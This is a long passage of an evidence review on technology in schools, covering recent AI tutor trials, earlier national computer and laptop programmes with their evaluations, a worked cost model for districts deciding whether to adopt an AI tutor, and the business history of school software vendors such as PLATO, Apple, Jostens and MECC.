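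But the pupils never dealt with the AI alone. Tutors changed about a quarter of its messages, rarely because of a mistake. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Most often they adjusted the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. Oreopoulos and Low add that the platform presented every tutor to pupils as human and opened the chat for them. Pupils in Tennessee, by contrast, had to decide to ask a machine for help.

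In Sierra Leone, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini on objectives their teacher had set, then discussed the work in class. The gain is larger than in most software trials, and it came from lessons pupils would have had anyway. It fits an older pattern in which software helps most where ordinary teaching is weak. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in Ghana in which pupils who used an AI tutor through WhatsApp twice a week gained 0.36 SD in mathematics, about as much as Mindspark's pupils in Delhi. In Sierra Leone, however, stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones, and Google helped to run that trial too.

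Both groups in Taiwan had the same chatbot, so the trial shows the benefit of choosing each pupil's next problem well, which older programs also tried to do. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) equates the 0.15 SD gain with "as much as six to nine months" of schooling. The organisation that paid for the Goblins study equated 0.11 SD with three months, while the librarians' summary of early computer research equated 0.30 SD with three months. These conversions are inconsistent, so schools would do better to compare the effect sizes.

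After-school programmes make it even harder to judge what AI adds because, as with Mindspark, pupils get extra teaching time as well as software. *From chalkboards to chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank programme of this kind in Nigeria.

### When a university simply switches it on

Two large university trials came out in the autumn of 2026 and had opposite results. The University of Maryland wanted to test an AI assistant it had built for its courses before giving it to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which enrolled 2,379 students in total.

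Where instructors taught sections of the same course, students with the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower and took part less in the course's online activities, by 0.90 SD. Liu and colleagues think the assistant may have drawn students away from work that was already helping them.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, welcomed the trial but questioned how to interpret it. One reason for caution is that only 30 instructors were randomly assigned, even though the trial included 2,379 students, so a few strict graders in one group could shift the average substantially. Across all the courses, the fall in grades was 0.29 SD and not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

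The other trial covered 7,200 students at 19 universities over three semesters. Researchers asked instructors to design whatever use of AI they thought would help their students. According to *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the students did better in supervised exams, where they couldn't use AI. An instructor who designs a tool has to decide what students will do with it, and has a reason to make sure they do it. The Maryland instructors, who got a ready-made assistant, had less reason to change their courses.

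Giving teachers AI does not guarantee that pupils learn more, though. In a trial with 193 teachers in Turkey, also in the Stanford update, teachers who got a chatbot used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their pupils became less motivated, average exam scores did not change, and scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Nobody had told these pupils that their teachers were using AI, so secrecy did not prevent the problem, although the headline of Meltzer's (2026) report on the update, *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, implies that it would. It seems more likely that the pupils noticed the lessons had got worse.

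### Would a better model change the results?

The models in these trials are already out of date. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish practice problems wrong, and today's models would rarely fail on high-school mathematics. When Google and Eedi published their trial, they advised anyone repeating it to use a newer model. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* warns that a tool may look different by the time researchers publish their findings, so schools can't rely only on trials of particular products.

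Earlier teaching software could choose a suitable exercise, but its hints were written in advance. An AI tutor can look at a pupil's working, identify the mistake and answer questions that the pupil asks in their own words. In terms of the Clark–Kozma debate, this is a teaching method that until recently only a human could deliver. Developers keep improving these tutors. Khan Academy reports that it cut Khanmigo's average response time by about three seconds, and that another change halved how often the tutor gave away the answer.

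Justin Reich doubts that more capable AI will make much difference. In Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026), he says that a century of school technology should lead people to expect modest gains. He points out that people also called the web and the smartphone unlike anything before them, and that schools are now banning phones. He thinks pupils mostly don't care much about the subjects they study but care "a ton about their teacher and their peers", which a more capable chatbot doesn't change.

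So far, the results in ordinary classrooms have matched the older record quite well. Mathematics software typically raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 SD in earlier trials, and the gains in Tennessee and Taiwan fall in that range. The gain in Sierra Leone was larger, but so was the gain in Delhi, where the program couldn't hold a conversation. In the trials where AI did especially well, a person or a procedure made pupils engage with it, as the human tutors on Eedi and the teachers in Sierra Leone did.

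Bastani and colleagues' estimates from the Turkish data imply that a plain chatbot that never made a mistake would have raised practice marks by 36 points, about as much as the guarded one. The estimated effect on exam marks was still slightly negative, at −3.5 points, though that could be due to chance. More accurate answers would have helped pupils more during practice without teaching them much more. Better models also make it easier to rely on a chatbot for homework. In the ALEKS study, graph problems gave students some protection against this because they were awkward to type into a chatbot, but a model that can read a graph from a photograph removes that obstacle.

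A more capable tutor would help more if it made pupils want to talk to it. Oreopoulos and Low couldn't rule out that a voice or a memory of earlier sessions would do this, and the pupils in Arizona liked a tutor that spoke. Sal Khan told Chalkbeat that the Tennessee trial had highlighted "how much motivation matters". In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically on the exercise page, but pupils wrote to it no more often than before. Khan Academy has since redesigned the program so that the tutor is active throughout practice and pupils no longer have to seek it out, but the trial had ended by then.

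## Did schools that moved early gain anything lasting?

Khan Academy could redesign its tutor after a disappointing trial, but a school system that has bought a technology for every pupil finds it much harder to change course. Moving early therefore makes sense only if early adopters tend to gain something that lasts. MIT researcher Justin Reich thinks they don't. In *History warns us to beware of AI hype for schools* (2025), he writes that he has never come across a country, state or city that adopted a digital technology quickly and saw lasting benefits for its pupils. He thinks teachers, pupils and families need years to work out how to use an invention well.

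Reich says he has been unable to find lasting benefits, but few governments have looked carefully for them. If nobody measured what pupils learned, a programme can't be counted as a success or a proven failure. The quality of the evaluation therefore matters as much as the result.

### France equips every school in a year

In January 1985 the French prime minister, Laurent Fabius, announced Informatique pour tous ("computing for all"), a plan to put computers in every state school, open them to the public and train 110,000 teachers, all within the year. The plan was also meant to help French manufacturers such as Thomson. Baudé (2015), in *Le plan « Informatique pour tous »*, recalls that one minister kept reminding officials of the elections due in March 1986.

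The plan added 120,000 machines to the 40,000 that schools already had. About 12,000 schools got a set of cheap home computers connected to one professional machine, which sent them programs. Another 33,000 primary schools each got a single home computer that used a television as its screen. The plan cost just over 2 billion francs, more than half of it for hardware.

Teachers were paid to train for 48 hours over six days of their holidays. Archambault (2015), in *Le plan Informatique pour tous dans l'académie de Créteil*, reports on a survey of 3,380 teachers who took the course near Paris. They liked the trainers, and 72% gave the teaching methods the top mark. They were less happy with the software, since some programs for French lessons contained glaring spelling mistakes. Most learned to operate the machines but did not seem ready to use them with a class, and nearly all wanted more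 training.

The government lost the election, and its successor closed the offices that ran the plan. In 1987 the education ministry told local councils that equipping primary schools was their job. An official catalogue had once listed about 700 programs, but by 1989–90 it listed only 160.

Neither Baudé nor Archambault measures what pupils learned. Both held senior posts in an association that promoted computing in schools, and both defend the plan. Baudé argues that it is unfair to judge the plan by what happened after a new government abandoned it. That is reasonable, but a government that rushes out a plan before an election should expect its successor to be less committed to it.

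### Maine gives every seventh grader a laptop

In late 1999 Maine had a budget surplus, and its governor, Angus King, proposed spending it on laptops to prepare pupils for a high-technology economy. In the autumn of 2002, more than 17,000 seventh graders received laptops, and eighth graders followed a year later. *A Middle School One-to-One Laptop Program* (Silvernail, Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) put the cost at about $591 per laptop per year in 2009–10, or 5.4% of what Maine spent on each pupil. The state paid $308 of the $591. The rest is local costs, estimated from the 28 of 155 districts that sent usable figures.

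In a 2010 survey, three-quarters of the Maine teachers who replied said they taught with the laptops at least a few times a week, so low use can't explain a lack of results.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from writing. Eighth graders' average score on Maine's state writing test rose by 0.32 SD between 2000 and 2005. Pupils who took the 2005 test by hand did as well as those who typed, so the rise was not just a matter of getting better at writing on a screen. But every middle school in Maine had laptops by then, so there were no similar schools in the state without them for comparison. Silvernail and colleagues argue that the laptops explain at least part of the rise because no other change reached every school. A gradual improvement in how Maine taught writing could have had the same effect, though. *Does Maine's Middle School Laptop Program Improve Learning?* (Silvernail, 2005) also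 quotes a 2004 newspaper report which found that the first pupils with laptops scored no better after two years.

Maine ran one randomised trial, in which teachers at some schools got two years of training in teaching mathematics with laptops. Their pupils' scores rose by 22.5 percentage points, compared with 20.1 for other pupils. But both groups had laptops, so the trial tested the training rather than the laptops.

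From 2009, high schools could choose whether to join Maine's laptop programme. *An Economics Major Asks, Are Laptops in Maine Schools Helping Students?* (Goldfine, 2018) describes how Eric Giesler, a student at Bowdoin College, compared 46 schools that joined with 53 that did not, using data from before and after the laptops arrived. He found little or no effect on mathematics, reading or writing. Giesler did not recommend ending the programme, because the tests did not measure the computer skills that pupils had probably gained. Paul LePage, then Maine's governor, called the programme a "massive failure" in WGBH's *Do Laptops Help Learning?* (2017), which reported no measurable rise in state scores after 15 years, at a cost of about $12 million a year.

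The programme has outlasted both governors. *Maine Learning Technology Initiative 2024–25 Evaluation Report* (Witherspoon, Auchstetter and colleagues, 2025) found that 238 schools took part in 2024–25, about 40% of the state's public schools. Only 5% of teachers had taken training from the programme's own coaches, and the evaluation used questionnaires to judge the programme's effect on pupils. Maine's writing scores may be a real exception to Reich's rule. The state could have tested this by giving laptops to a randomly chosen half of its schools a year before the others.

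### Peru holds a lottery

Peru chose schools at random to receive laptops from One Laptop per Child, and researchers followed the results for ten years. The project, which began at MIT's Media Lab, designed a sturdy, simple laptop for children in poor countries. Its founders promised a $100 machine, but governments paid about $200. Peru bought about 902,000, more than any other country, which would have cost about $180 million at that price. Peru spent about $461 on each primary pupil in 2009, so one laptop cost more than two-fifths of that amount.

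Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, tested the programme in 318 rural primary schools. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but after 15 months the pupils with laptops did no better in their schoolwork. Supporters could reply that 15 months was too short.

*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 rural schools for a decade. It found that laptops had no significant effect on schools' test results, on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school, or on whether they enrolled at university. There was some evidence that slightly fewer pupils moved up a grade on time in schools that received laptops.

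The trial was also large enough to have found a fairly small benefit. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that the laptops could not plausibly have raised second-grade scores by more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics or 0.03 in reading. Schools that lost the lottery later got laptops too, about 0.4 per pupil by 2019, which would have hidden part of any benefit but would not have hidden a large one.

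The pupils' skill at using the laptops improved by 0.40 standard deviations. Their skill with ordinary computers improved much less, and they got no better at using the internet, which the laptops could not access. Teachers were supposed to receive a week of training, but those in schools with the laptops had no better digital skills than those in schools without them, and used computers only slightly more in class.

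Cueto and colleagues also mention a study with more positive results, on Peruvian schools that got internet access. Second graders' scores were 0.02 to 0.03 SD higher one year after connection and 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five years. The connections weren't randomly assigned, but the pattern fits Reich's view that schools learn slowly. An evaluation after one or two years could therefore miss a real benefit.

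### Los Angeles buys iPads

Los Angeles began its programme in August 2013. American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the CCTP* describes a plan to give every teacher and pupil a device within five years, in a district that then had about 640,000 pupils. The aims were to make lessons more engaging, prepare for new national standards and give poor children the same technology as rich ones. The district chose iPads preloaded with lessons from the publisher Pearson and expected the programme to cost $1.3 billion.

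Education Week's *L.A. District Finds Use of iPad Curriculum Limited* (2014) reports that evaluators visited 245 classrooms and found only one teacher using the district's iPad curriculum. District staff had been so busy handing out iPads that they had paid little attention to how teachers would use them.

The district had stopped buying iPads the month before. *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative* (Margolin, Heppen and colleagues, 2015) found that the programme was better organised in its second year, but some schools still waited until January or February for devices. Wireless connections often failed, and 40% of elementary schools in the programme lacked enough bandwidth. Teachers mostly used the technology to show things to the whole class, which needs only one computer and a projector. The evaluators had planned to study pupils' results but gave up because the programme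 kept changing.

By April 2015, Los Angeles had paid Apple almost $73.7 million for 120,400 iPads (Molnar, 2015, *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula*). The district then demanded a refund for the lessons. LAist reports that Pearson agreed to pay $4.2 million and to cover a $2.25 million credit from Lenovo, which had supplied other computers. The two amounts total less than a tenth of what the district had paid Apple.

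Of these four programmes, only Peru's had a long randomised trial whose results support Reich. The Los Angeles programme shows how easily a rushed purchase can go wrong, but not what pupils would have learned if the lessons and the wireless network had worked.

### A possible exception in rural China

The best evidence against Reich comes from a programme that China started in 2004. Over four years the government sent DVD players, satellite receivers and computers to rural schools with a total of more than 100 million pupils. It also had some of the country's best teachers record lessons in Beijing, and rural classes watched the recordings with their own teacher in the room. The programme cost 11.1 billion yuan, or about 110 yuan per pupil (some $13 at the time).

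In *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development*, Bianchi, Lu and Song (2020) compared people who were young enough to use computer-assisted learning in middle school with people who were slightly too old. Because the equipment reached some counties up to three years before others, they could also check whether the timing of the differences matched its arrival in each county. Seven to ten years later, those who had used it had 0.85 more years of schooling, scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics and Chinese, and earned 59% more.

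The earnings figure is hard to believe. Another year of schooling usually raises pay by about 10%, so most of the gain would need another explanation. The government did not choose counties at random, and it was abolishing rural school fees during the same years. The gains in schooling and test scores are more plausible, and even half of them would be a lasting benefit from a technology that spread quickly.

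But the computers probably weren't responsible. Bianchi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the recorded lessons. In Richard Clark's comparison, the DVD was the truck that delivers the groceries, and the better teacher was the food. Peru, by contrast, gave laptops to children whose teachers had little idea what to do with them.

### Did the BBC Micro create Britain's programmers?

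Many British people would cite the BBC Micro as another exception. Britain subsidised it for schools in the early 1980s, and later had a strong software and games industry. In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, accused the country of throwing away this heritage by teaching children to use software without showing them how to make it.

For *The legacy of BBC Micro*, Blyth looked for evidence in a 2012 online survey that 292 people completed. About 87% had used a BBC Micro, and many remembered it very fondly. One respondent, Dan, who had founded companies in Silicon Valley and worked for Apple and Google, wrote, "I owe my career to the BBC Micro." But he also recalled being fascinated by computers from the moment his mother switched on a Sinclair ZX81, a cheaper machine she had bought herself.

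Blyth invited people who were interested in 1980s computing, including about 150 chosen as likely innovators or entrepreneurs. The survey could not reach people who used a BBC Micro at school and became nurses or plumbers. If 87% of nurses and plumbers had also used one, having used the machine would not help predict who became a programmer.

Even among these enthusiasts, 54% first used a computer at home and 31% at school. Many taught themselves to program from magazines. One remembered that pupils were lucky to get half an hour to an hour a week on the school's BBC Micro, and that he got about two sessions a year. People who had owned a BBC Micro were somewhat more likely than all respondents to work in software development (67% against 58%), but no more likely to work in games (8.3% of both groups). Only 106 owners answered the question, so Blyth calls the differences tentative. Blyth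 judges that the BBC's computing project mattered mainly in the home.

The BBC Micro left one legacy that is easy to trace. Its maker, Acorn, developed the first ARM chip, and most smartphones now use processors based on ARM's designs. This greatly benefited the industry, but it came from what Acorn's engineers learned rather than from pupils' learning.

Studies of computers and earnings don't show whether schools that moved early gave their pupils a lasting advantage, because they mostly follow people who didn't attend those schools. Researchers in California gave computers to randomly chosen community-college students and tracked their earnings for seven years. They found no evidence of an effect, but their estimates were not precise. In survey data, people with a home computer earned much more than people without one, presumably in part because better-paid families buy more computers.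 A British study with detailed records of computer use and pay followed people who had left school before the microcomputer arrived.

A better study of the 1980s may still be possible. Blyth describes how much British local authorities varied in training teachers. Some had a knowledgeable adviser, and others had nobody who knew what a computer was. Researchers could compare the later careers of pupils from similar places on either side of a boundary between two such authorities. Those pupils are now in their forties and fifties, so tax records would cover most of their working lives.

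### South Korea retreats and Estonia leaps

South Korea adopted AI in schools earlier than almost any other country. In March 2025 it introduced AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computing in four grades. The software tracked pupils' answers and chose exercises at their level, much as Mindspark did in Delhi. The government had planned to make the textbooks compulsory. After teachers and parents protested, it let schools decide for the first year, and only about a third signed up.

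In August 2025, after a change of government, the National Assembly reclassified the AI textbooks as supplementary material. Schools no longer had to plan for them, and publishers lost the guaranteed market they had invested in. Opponents had objected to the cost, the extra screen time, the use of children's data and the lack of evidence that pupils would learn more. Teachers also complained of technical faults and extra work. After about one term of use, it was too early to tell whether the textbooks helped, and as in France, politicians made the decision without a good measure of learning.

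Estonia has been more deliberate. Its AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11, and also trained their teachers. The government requested a version of ChatGPT that asks pupils questions, and they have had it for little more than a year. Any results so far could show only a short-term effect, and because the launch was national, there are few similar Estonian pupils outside the programme to compare with those in it.

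The programme takes its name from Tiger Leap, which began putting computers and internet connections into Estonian schools in 1997. Estonian 15-year-olds have since scored at or near the top of Europe in PISA. Estonia therefore appears to be an exception to Reich's claim that the first countries to connect their classrooms do not stand out in education. But Estonia first took part in PISA in 2006, so the test can't show whether its pupils were already doing well before the computers came.

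### Buy, wait or test?

Early adopters' disappointments do not prove that a school should always wait. Suppose a district of 10,000 pupils is deciding whether to use an AI tutor over the next six years. The figures below are invented, except the cost of evaluating a pilot, which is the amount Los Angeles paid for a review of its iPad programme, according to K-12 Dive.

- The tutor costs $100 per pupil per year, including training, or $1 million in total.
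- If it works, the extra learning is worth $300 per pupil per year, or $3 million in total. If it fails, it is worth nothing.
- There is one chance in four that it works.
- After two years, reliable evidence from elsewhere shows whether it does.
- Instead of relying on that evidence, the district can run its own randomised pilot, with 2,000 pupils using the tutor for two years. Evaluating the pilot costs $340,000.

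A tutor that works leaves the district $2 million better off each year, and one that fails leaves it $1 million worse off. The average result of each choice is then:

one year of using an untested tutor = ¼ × $2m − ¾ × $1m = −$0.25m

buy now and keep it for six years = 6 × −$0.25m = −$1.5m

wait, then buy for four years if it works = ¼ × 4 × $2m = $2m

buy now, then drop it after two years unless the evidence is good = 2 × −$0.25m + $2m = $1.5m

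run a pilot, then buy for four years if it works = 20% × 2 × −$0.25m − $0.34m + $2m ≈ $1.6m

Waiting does best on these assumptions. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Choice | Original assumptions | Only a 50% chance of reliable evidence from elsewhere | A 50% chance that the tutor works | The tutor also replaces harmful chatbot use at home, worth $50 per pupil per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
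| Buy now and keep it | −$1.5m | −$1.5m | $3.0m | $1.5m |
| Buy now, drop it unless the evidence is good | $1.5m | $0.5m | **$5.0m** | **$3.0m** |
| Wait two years | **$2.0m** | $1.0m | $4.0m | $2.5m |
| Run a pilot | $1.6m | **$1.6m** | $3.9m | $2.3m |

Waiting is the better choice in the first column because someone else pays for the evidence. If every district waits, there will be no evidence, and the pilot becomes the better choice. With the original figures, waiting beats the pilot only if the chance of getting good evidence from elsewhere is above about 78%.

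Waiting also means that, if the tutor works, each pupil misses $600 worth of learning in two years, and the oldest leave school without ever using it. The table includes this loss, which matters more when the tutor is likely to work. On these figures, buying now is better than waiting if the tutor has more than a one in three chance of working, provided the district will drop it if it fails.

Home use can also change whether it is better to buy now or wait. If a school's AI tutor drew pupils away from having a chatbot do their homework, it could be worth buying even if it taught them little. That benefit would need to be worth only $25 per pupil per year to make buying now as good as waiting. It is doubtful that pupils would switch, though. Pupils in Tennessee mostly ignored a tutor that asked them questions, and at home they can just as easily open an ordinary chatbot that gives them answers.

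In every column, buying the tutor now and keeping it regardless is worse than buying it now and being willing to stop. Los Angeles could not undo its purchase of iPads, but a district can usually let a software subscription lapse. It may not want to, however, because teachers can grow attached to software that does not raise scores, as they did in the federal trial.

Reich suggests that teachers compare pupils' new work with similar work from about 2022. This is quick and cheap, but like Maine's writing scores, it can't separate the effect of the technology from the effects of everything else that changed. A district that has already decided to buy can run a better test at little extra cost. It can seldom train every school at once, so it can draw lots to decide which schools start first and compare their pupils with pupils at the schools still waiting.

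## Did selling to schools make money?

Apple got paid for the iPads it sold to Los Angeles, though Los Angeles got little benefit from them. Apple had also sold computers to schools successfully for well over a decade in the 1980s and 1990s. Other companies found schools less profitable. Control Data spent heavily on a teaching system that few schools could afford. Jostens, a maker of class rings, reached the top of the school software market by buying other companies, then sold the business at a low price. MECC, Minnesota's school computing consortium, made some of the best-loved school software of the period and was eventually owned by a toy company.

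### PLATO cost too much for schools

Control Data, a Minneapolis maker of large computers, acquired the rights to PLATO, the University of Illinois teaching system, in 1976. By then, according to Invention & Technology's *Internet Dreams, 1979*, one central computer could deliver lessons to as many as 1,000 people at once and track each student's progress. Users at different terminals could also chat, post on message boards and play games together.

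Most schools couldn't afford Control Data's PLATO system. Greenspun (2018), in *PLATO and CDC*, quotes Brian Dear's history of PLATO, in which an engineer named Hill recalls building a new terminal for about $1,300 in the mid-1970s. Hill wanted to add $100 to the cost and sell it at that price, but the marketing staff set the price at over $8,000. Thirty terminals for a classroom would therefore have cost more than $240,000, instead of about $42,000 at Hill's price. By 1984 an Apple cost about half as much as a PLATO terminal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Control Data graduates from Plato into the computer big-time*. Even MECC, in Control Data's home state, turned PLATO down and bought Apples instead.

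The lessons were expensive too. In *An Interview with Donald L. Bitzer* (Hochheiser, 1988), PLATO's inventor described one course that had cost Control Data $300,000 to write. At $20 an hour, students would have to spend a total of 15,000 hours on it to cover that cost, which Control Data estimated would take ten years even if every likely customer signed up. Bitzer thought the company could have made the course for $20,000 by adapting lessons that Illinois staff had already written and tested.

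Bitzer also thought many of the salesmen were the wrong people for the job. They knew how to sell large computers, and some had joined the PLATO effort mainly because they weren't busy elsewhere. Norris sometimes gave a school about 16 terminals free for a year, but the price after that was so high that many schools had to drop out.

PLATO did better with airlines, power companies, banks and other businesses that had to train staff to meet regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration was still using it to train air traffic controllers in the 2000s. Faster training saves an employer wages, but teaching fractions faster doesn't save a school money, because it still has to teach the same children until the end of the year.

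### Did PLATO bring down Control Data?

Douglas Noble, a historian and critic of school computing, writes in the ASCD article that Control Data put more than a billion dollars into PLATO and became so absorbed in it that the company "disintegrated". The Los Angeles Times' *Control Data's Chief Under Fire* (1986) gives a slightly lower figure of $900 million. The table compares this spending with other sums from the same years.

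| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment in PLATO by the start of 1986 | $900 million |
| Ten years of work on a new range of large computers, launched in 1984 | $350 million |
| Total profit in 1981, 1982 and 1983 | $488 million |
| Loss in 1985 | $567.5 million |
| Short-term bank debt in default at the start of 1986 | $309 million |

The Los Angeles Times' *Control Data reported a loss of $297.9* (1986) shows that nearly all of the loss came from the computer business. Disk drives and other equipment that attached to computers had brought in about 30% of the company's revenue. American and Japanese competitors then offered better drives at lower prices, just as demand fell. Within a year, Control Data cut that division from 17,500 jobs to about 9,000.

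The figures mostly support Norris's claim that disk drives caused Control Data's crisis, though he had an obvious reason not to blame PLATO. Spending on PLATO averaged about $53 million a year over the 17 years to 1985, less than a tenth of the company's loss in 1985. PLATO had also made its first quarterly profit at the end of 1983, before the crisis.

PLATO still left the company weaker. It cost more than twice as much as the new range of computers, at a time when Control Data badly needed new products. A 1985 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive describes ageing products and too little cash to replace them. Customers were also moving away from large central computers. According to MPR News' *William C. Norris, founder of Control Data, dies at 95* (2006), the workforce fell from 60,000 in 1984 to 17,000 in 1989, the year the company sold PLATO.

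### Apple sold schools the computer it already made

Apple didn't have to recover the cost of the Apple II from schools, because it had designed the computer for the general market. Homes bought it too, as did many businesses that wanted to run the spreadsheet VisiCalc. Schools accounted for about a fifth of Apple's sales in 1982. In 1983 Apple redesigned the machine around custom chips that were much cheaper to make, so it could cut the price and still earn a good profit. *An Apple (II) for Teacher* credits the Apple II with supporting the company through the failure of two newer computers, the Apple III and the Lisa.

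*Computer Sales Fall, but Not in Schools* (Chion-Kenney, 1985) reported that schools kept buying computers in 1985, when demand from homes fell well short of the industry's forecasts and computer makers closed plants and laid off staff. Texas and Louisiana, for example, were about to make computing courses compulsory, so their schools needed machines by September. Apple had 50.9% of the school market in the autumn of 1984, followed by Radio Shack with 19.7%, Commodore with 15.2% and IBM with 3.5%.

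By June 1987 about 60% of the 1.68 million computers used for teaching in public schools were Apples. The next year Apple raised the price of a fully equipped Apple IIGS, its newest school model, by about $340. Education Week (1988) reports that the company blamed expensive components and strong demand. Schools could have switched to IBM, which took 22% of school sales in 1986–87, but their teachers knew Apples and their software ran only on Apples.

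Apple also reached schools that couldn't afford more computers. Under a scheme called Apples for the Students, families collected supermarket receipts and schools exchanged them for equipment. A school needed $160,000 worth of receipts to get one Apple IIGS. *‘Apples for Students’* (West, 1991) reports that a marketing firm bought the computers from Apple and resold them to the supermarkets at a profit. The firm said the scheme had delivered more than $100 million worth of goods in three years. Analysts thought the supermarkets passed the cost on to shoppers.

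By 1996 Apple's share of school computers had fallen to 40%, as schools bought more machines that ran Microsoft's Windows. But an analyst quoted in *Apple To Aim New Computer at School Market* (Trotter, 1996) said Apple had just had its best quarter ever for school revenue, during a deep slump in its overall sales. Revenue is not profit, but Apple probably would not have pursued schools for nearly 20 years if it were losing money on them.

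### Jostens led its market and still lost

Jostens knew schools well from selling class rings, yearbooks and photographs. In the late 1980s its chairman, William Lurton, moved the company into integrated learning systems. These packages ran on a central computer in the school, taught lessons, tested pupils and kept records for the teacher. Education Week reported sales of more than $175 million for such systems in 1989, and an analyst expected the market to more than double within three years.

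Lurton bought one software company after another. The last, in 1992, was Wicat, a major competitor, and the purchase gave Jostens more than 60% of the market. Its software subsidiary, Jostens Learning, had revenue of $172 million that year. But the subsidiary's programs ran only on its own expensive systems, and schools increasingly wanted software for the computers they already had. School budget cuts made things worse. Lurton lost his job in 1993.

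Noble also dates the sale of Jostens Learning to 1993, but Education Week reported it as news in May 1995. Tech Monitor gives the terms as $50 million in cash, a $36 million note payable after eight years, and a $4 million note convertible into shares. The total was $90 million for a business with annual sales of $120 million, and Jostens would wait years for much of it.

The parent company, Jostens, soon recovered, going from a loss of $16.2 million in the year to June 1994 to a profit of $50.4 million the year after. Sales of its class rings and yearbooks depend much less on school budgets because families pay for them.

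Patrick Suppes, the Stanford philosopher who argued in 1968 that computers would make schooling more personal, co-founded the second-largest supplier of these systems. The publisher Simon & Schuster bought the company in 1990, while the market was still growing.

### From Minnesota's schools to a toy company

Microcomputers replaced the shared statewide network that MECC was originally set up to run, but MECC still had a very good collection of software. Its best-known program was The Oregon Trail, in which pupils lead a party of pioneers 2,000 miles west and cope with hunger, illness and river crossings. Three student teachers had written it in 1971 for a history class.

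MECC gave its programs away at first. Later it sold licences that let a school make unlimited copies of a disk for a flat fee, which suited schools because they could put the program on every computer. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How You Wound Up Playing ‘The Oregon Trail’ in Computer Class*, MECC sold millions of copies of more than 300 products between 1975 and 1995. During those years the state gave up control, and MECC became a private company and then sold shares to the public.

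Education Week reported that by 1995, families were spending more on educational software than schools were. Late that year SoftKey, a publisher of cheap software for home computers, agreed to buy MECC for about $370 million in shares. A few months earlier, Jostens had sold the leading supplier of school systems for a quarter of that amount. The price for MECC was probably higher because investors expected home sales to keep growing.

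SoftKey also bought The Learning Company, which made the Reader Rabbit series, and took its name. SoftKey's own titles usually sold for much less than MECC's, according to Education Week. MECC had always supplied thorough notes to help teachers use its programs in lessons, but parents buying software in a shop had little reason to pay extra for them. Don Rawitsch, one of the creators of The Oregon Trail, told Smithsonian that the new owners cared more about consumers than education. They closed MECC in 1999.

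That same year the toy maker Mattel bought The Learning Company for about $3.5 billion. Heavy losses followed within months, and Mattel's chief executive resigned in early 2000. Later that year Mattel gave the business to an investment firm for no cash up front and a share of future proceeds. Much of the purchase price had been a bet on the home market. Schools hadn't caused the losses, but they no longer had a supplier that had understood them.

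### Why schools are hard to sell to

Public schools can usually spend only what politicians and voters give them. A new course requirement can create a rush of orders, as it did in Texas, and a bad budget can end it. Schools also buy slowly. Steve Jobs complained that a whole generation of children would leave before their schools got their first computer.

Selling to American schools also means selling to many separate customers. Dale LaFrenz of MECC described the schools as spread across a huge continent under "local control", so a sale to one district does little to win the next. Suppose a program costs $10 per pupil per year, and winning a district takes $10,000 of a salesperson's time. A district with 1,000 pupils pays $10,000 in the first year, which only covers that cost. A district with 400,000 pupils pays $4 million, and may take only a few times as much work to win. Small companies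 therefore have good reason to pursue the largest districts, even though losing one could ruin them.

Schools also worry that suppliers will discontinue what they buy. After IBM announced in 1985 that it would stop making the PCjr, a computer it had promoted to schools, a Texas official said that districts were getting "increasingly paranoid" about what to buy. IBM promised to keep supporting the machine, but a school expects to use a computer for years and can't easily replace it. This caution favours large, familiar companies, whether or not their products are better.

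Finally, the person who chooses the software is seldom the one who has to learn from it. An administrator may care most about price, privacy and whether it produces reports, while pupils care about other things, such as whether it is boring. A company can therefore sell many licences for a program that pupils hardly use, and schools may never buy one that pupils would learn from.

### Were schools a testing ground for other markets?

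Noble attributed the repeated failures to companies "using the education market in the service of technological product development" rather than mainly trying to improve education. In the 1960s, defence contractors looked for civilian uses for military technology, and federal education money gave them one. In the 1990s, publishers made educational CD-ROMs partly as practice for interactive television, which they expected to be the main business.

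Control Data doesn't fit Noble's view very well. One of its managers, Morris, wanted to charge businesses more for PLATO so that schools could pay less. Norris refused because he feared that staff who sold to businesses would forget about education. Greenspun also quotes a journalist, Randall Rothenberg, who thought the company was looking for new uses for its large computers because its government market was shrinking. That is closer to Noble's view, but Norris still put schools ahead of customers who were better able to pay.

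Jostens fits even less well, because it already sold to schools and wanted to sell them more. MECC wrote its software for teachers, and its owners only later used it to pursue the home market.

Apple is Noble's best example, since Jobs openly hoped that pupils would become customers. In 1996, Apple was about to launch a small portable computer for schools, which is another example because it reused technology from the Newton, Apple's handheld computer for adults. But schools were also valuable customers themselves. Apple kept making the IIe until 1993, ten years after its launch, when probably few people outside schools wanted one.

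Noble's claim that business leaders often didn't know what they were doing is better supported. Norris misjudged how much schools could pay, and Lurton what they wanted. Francis Keppel, a former US education commissioner who later ran a joint venture between General Electric and the publisher Time, said of the companies that entered the market in the 1960s, "All the companies flopped."

### AllHere and the attraction of a big district

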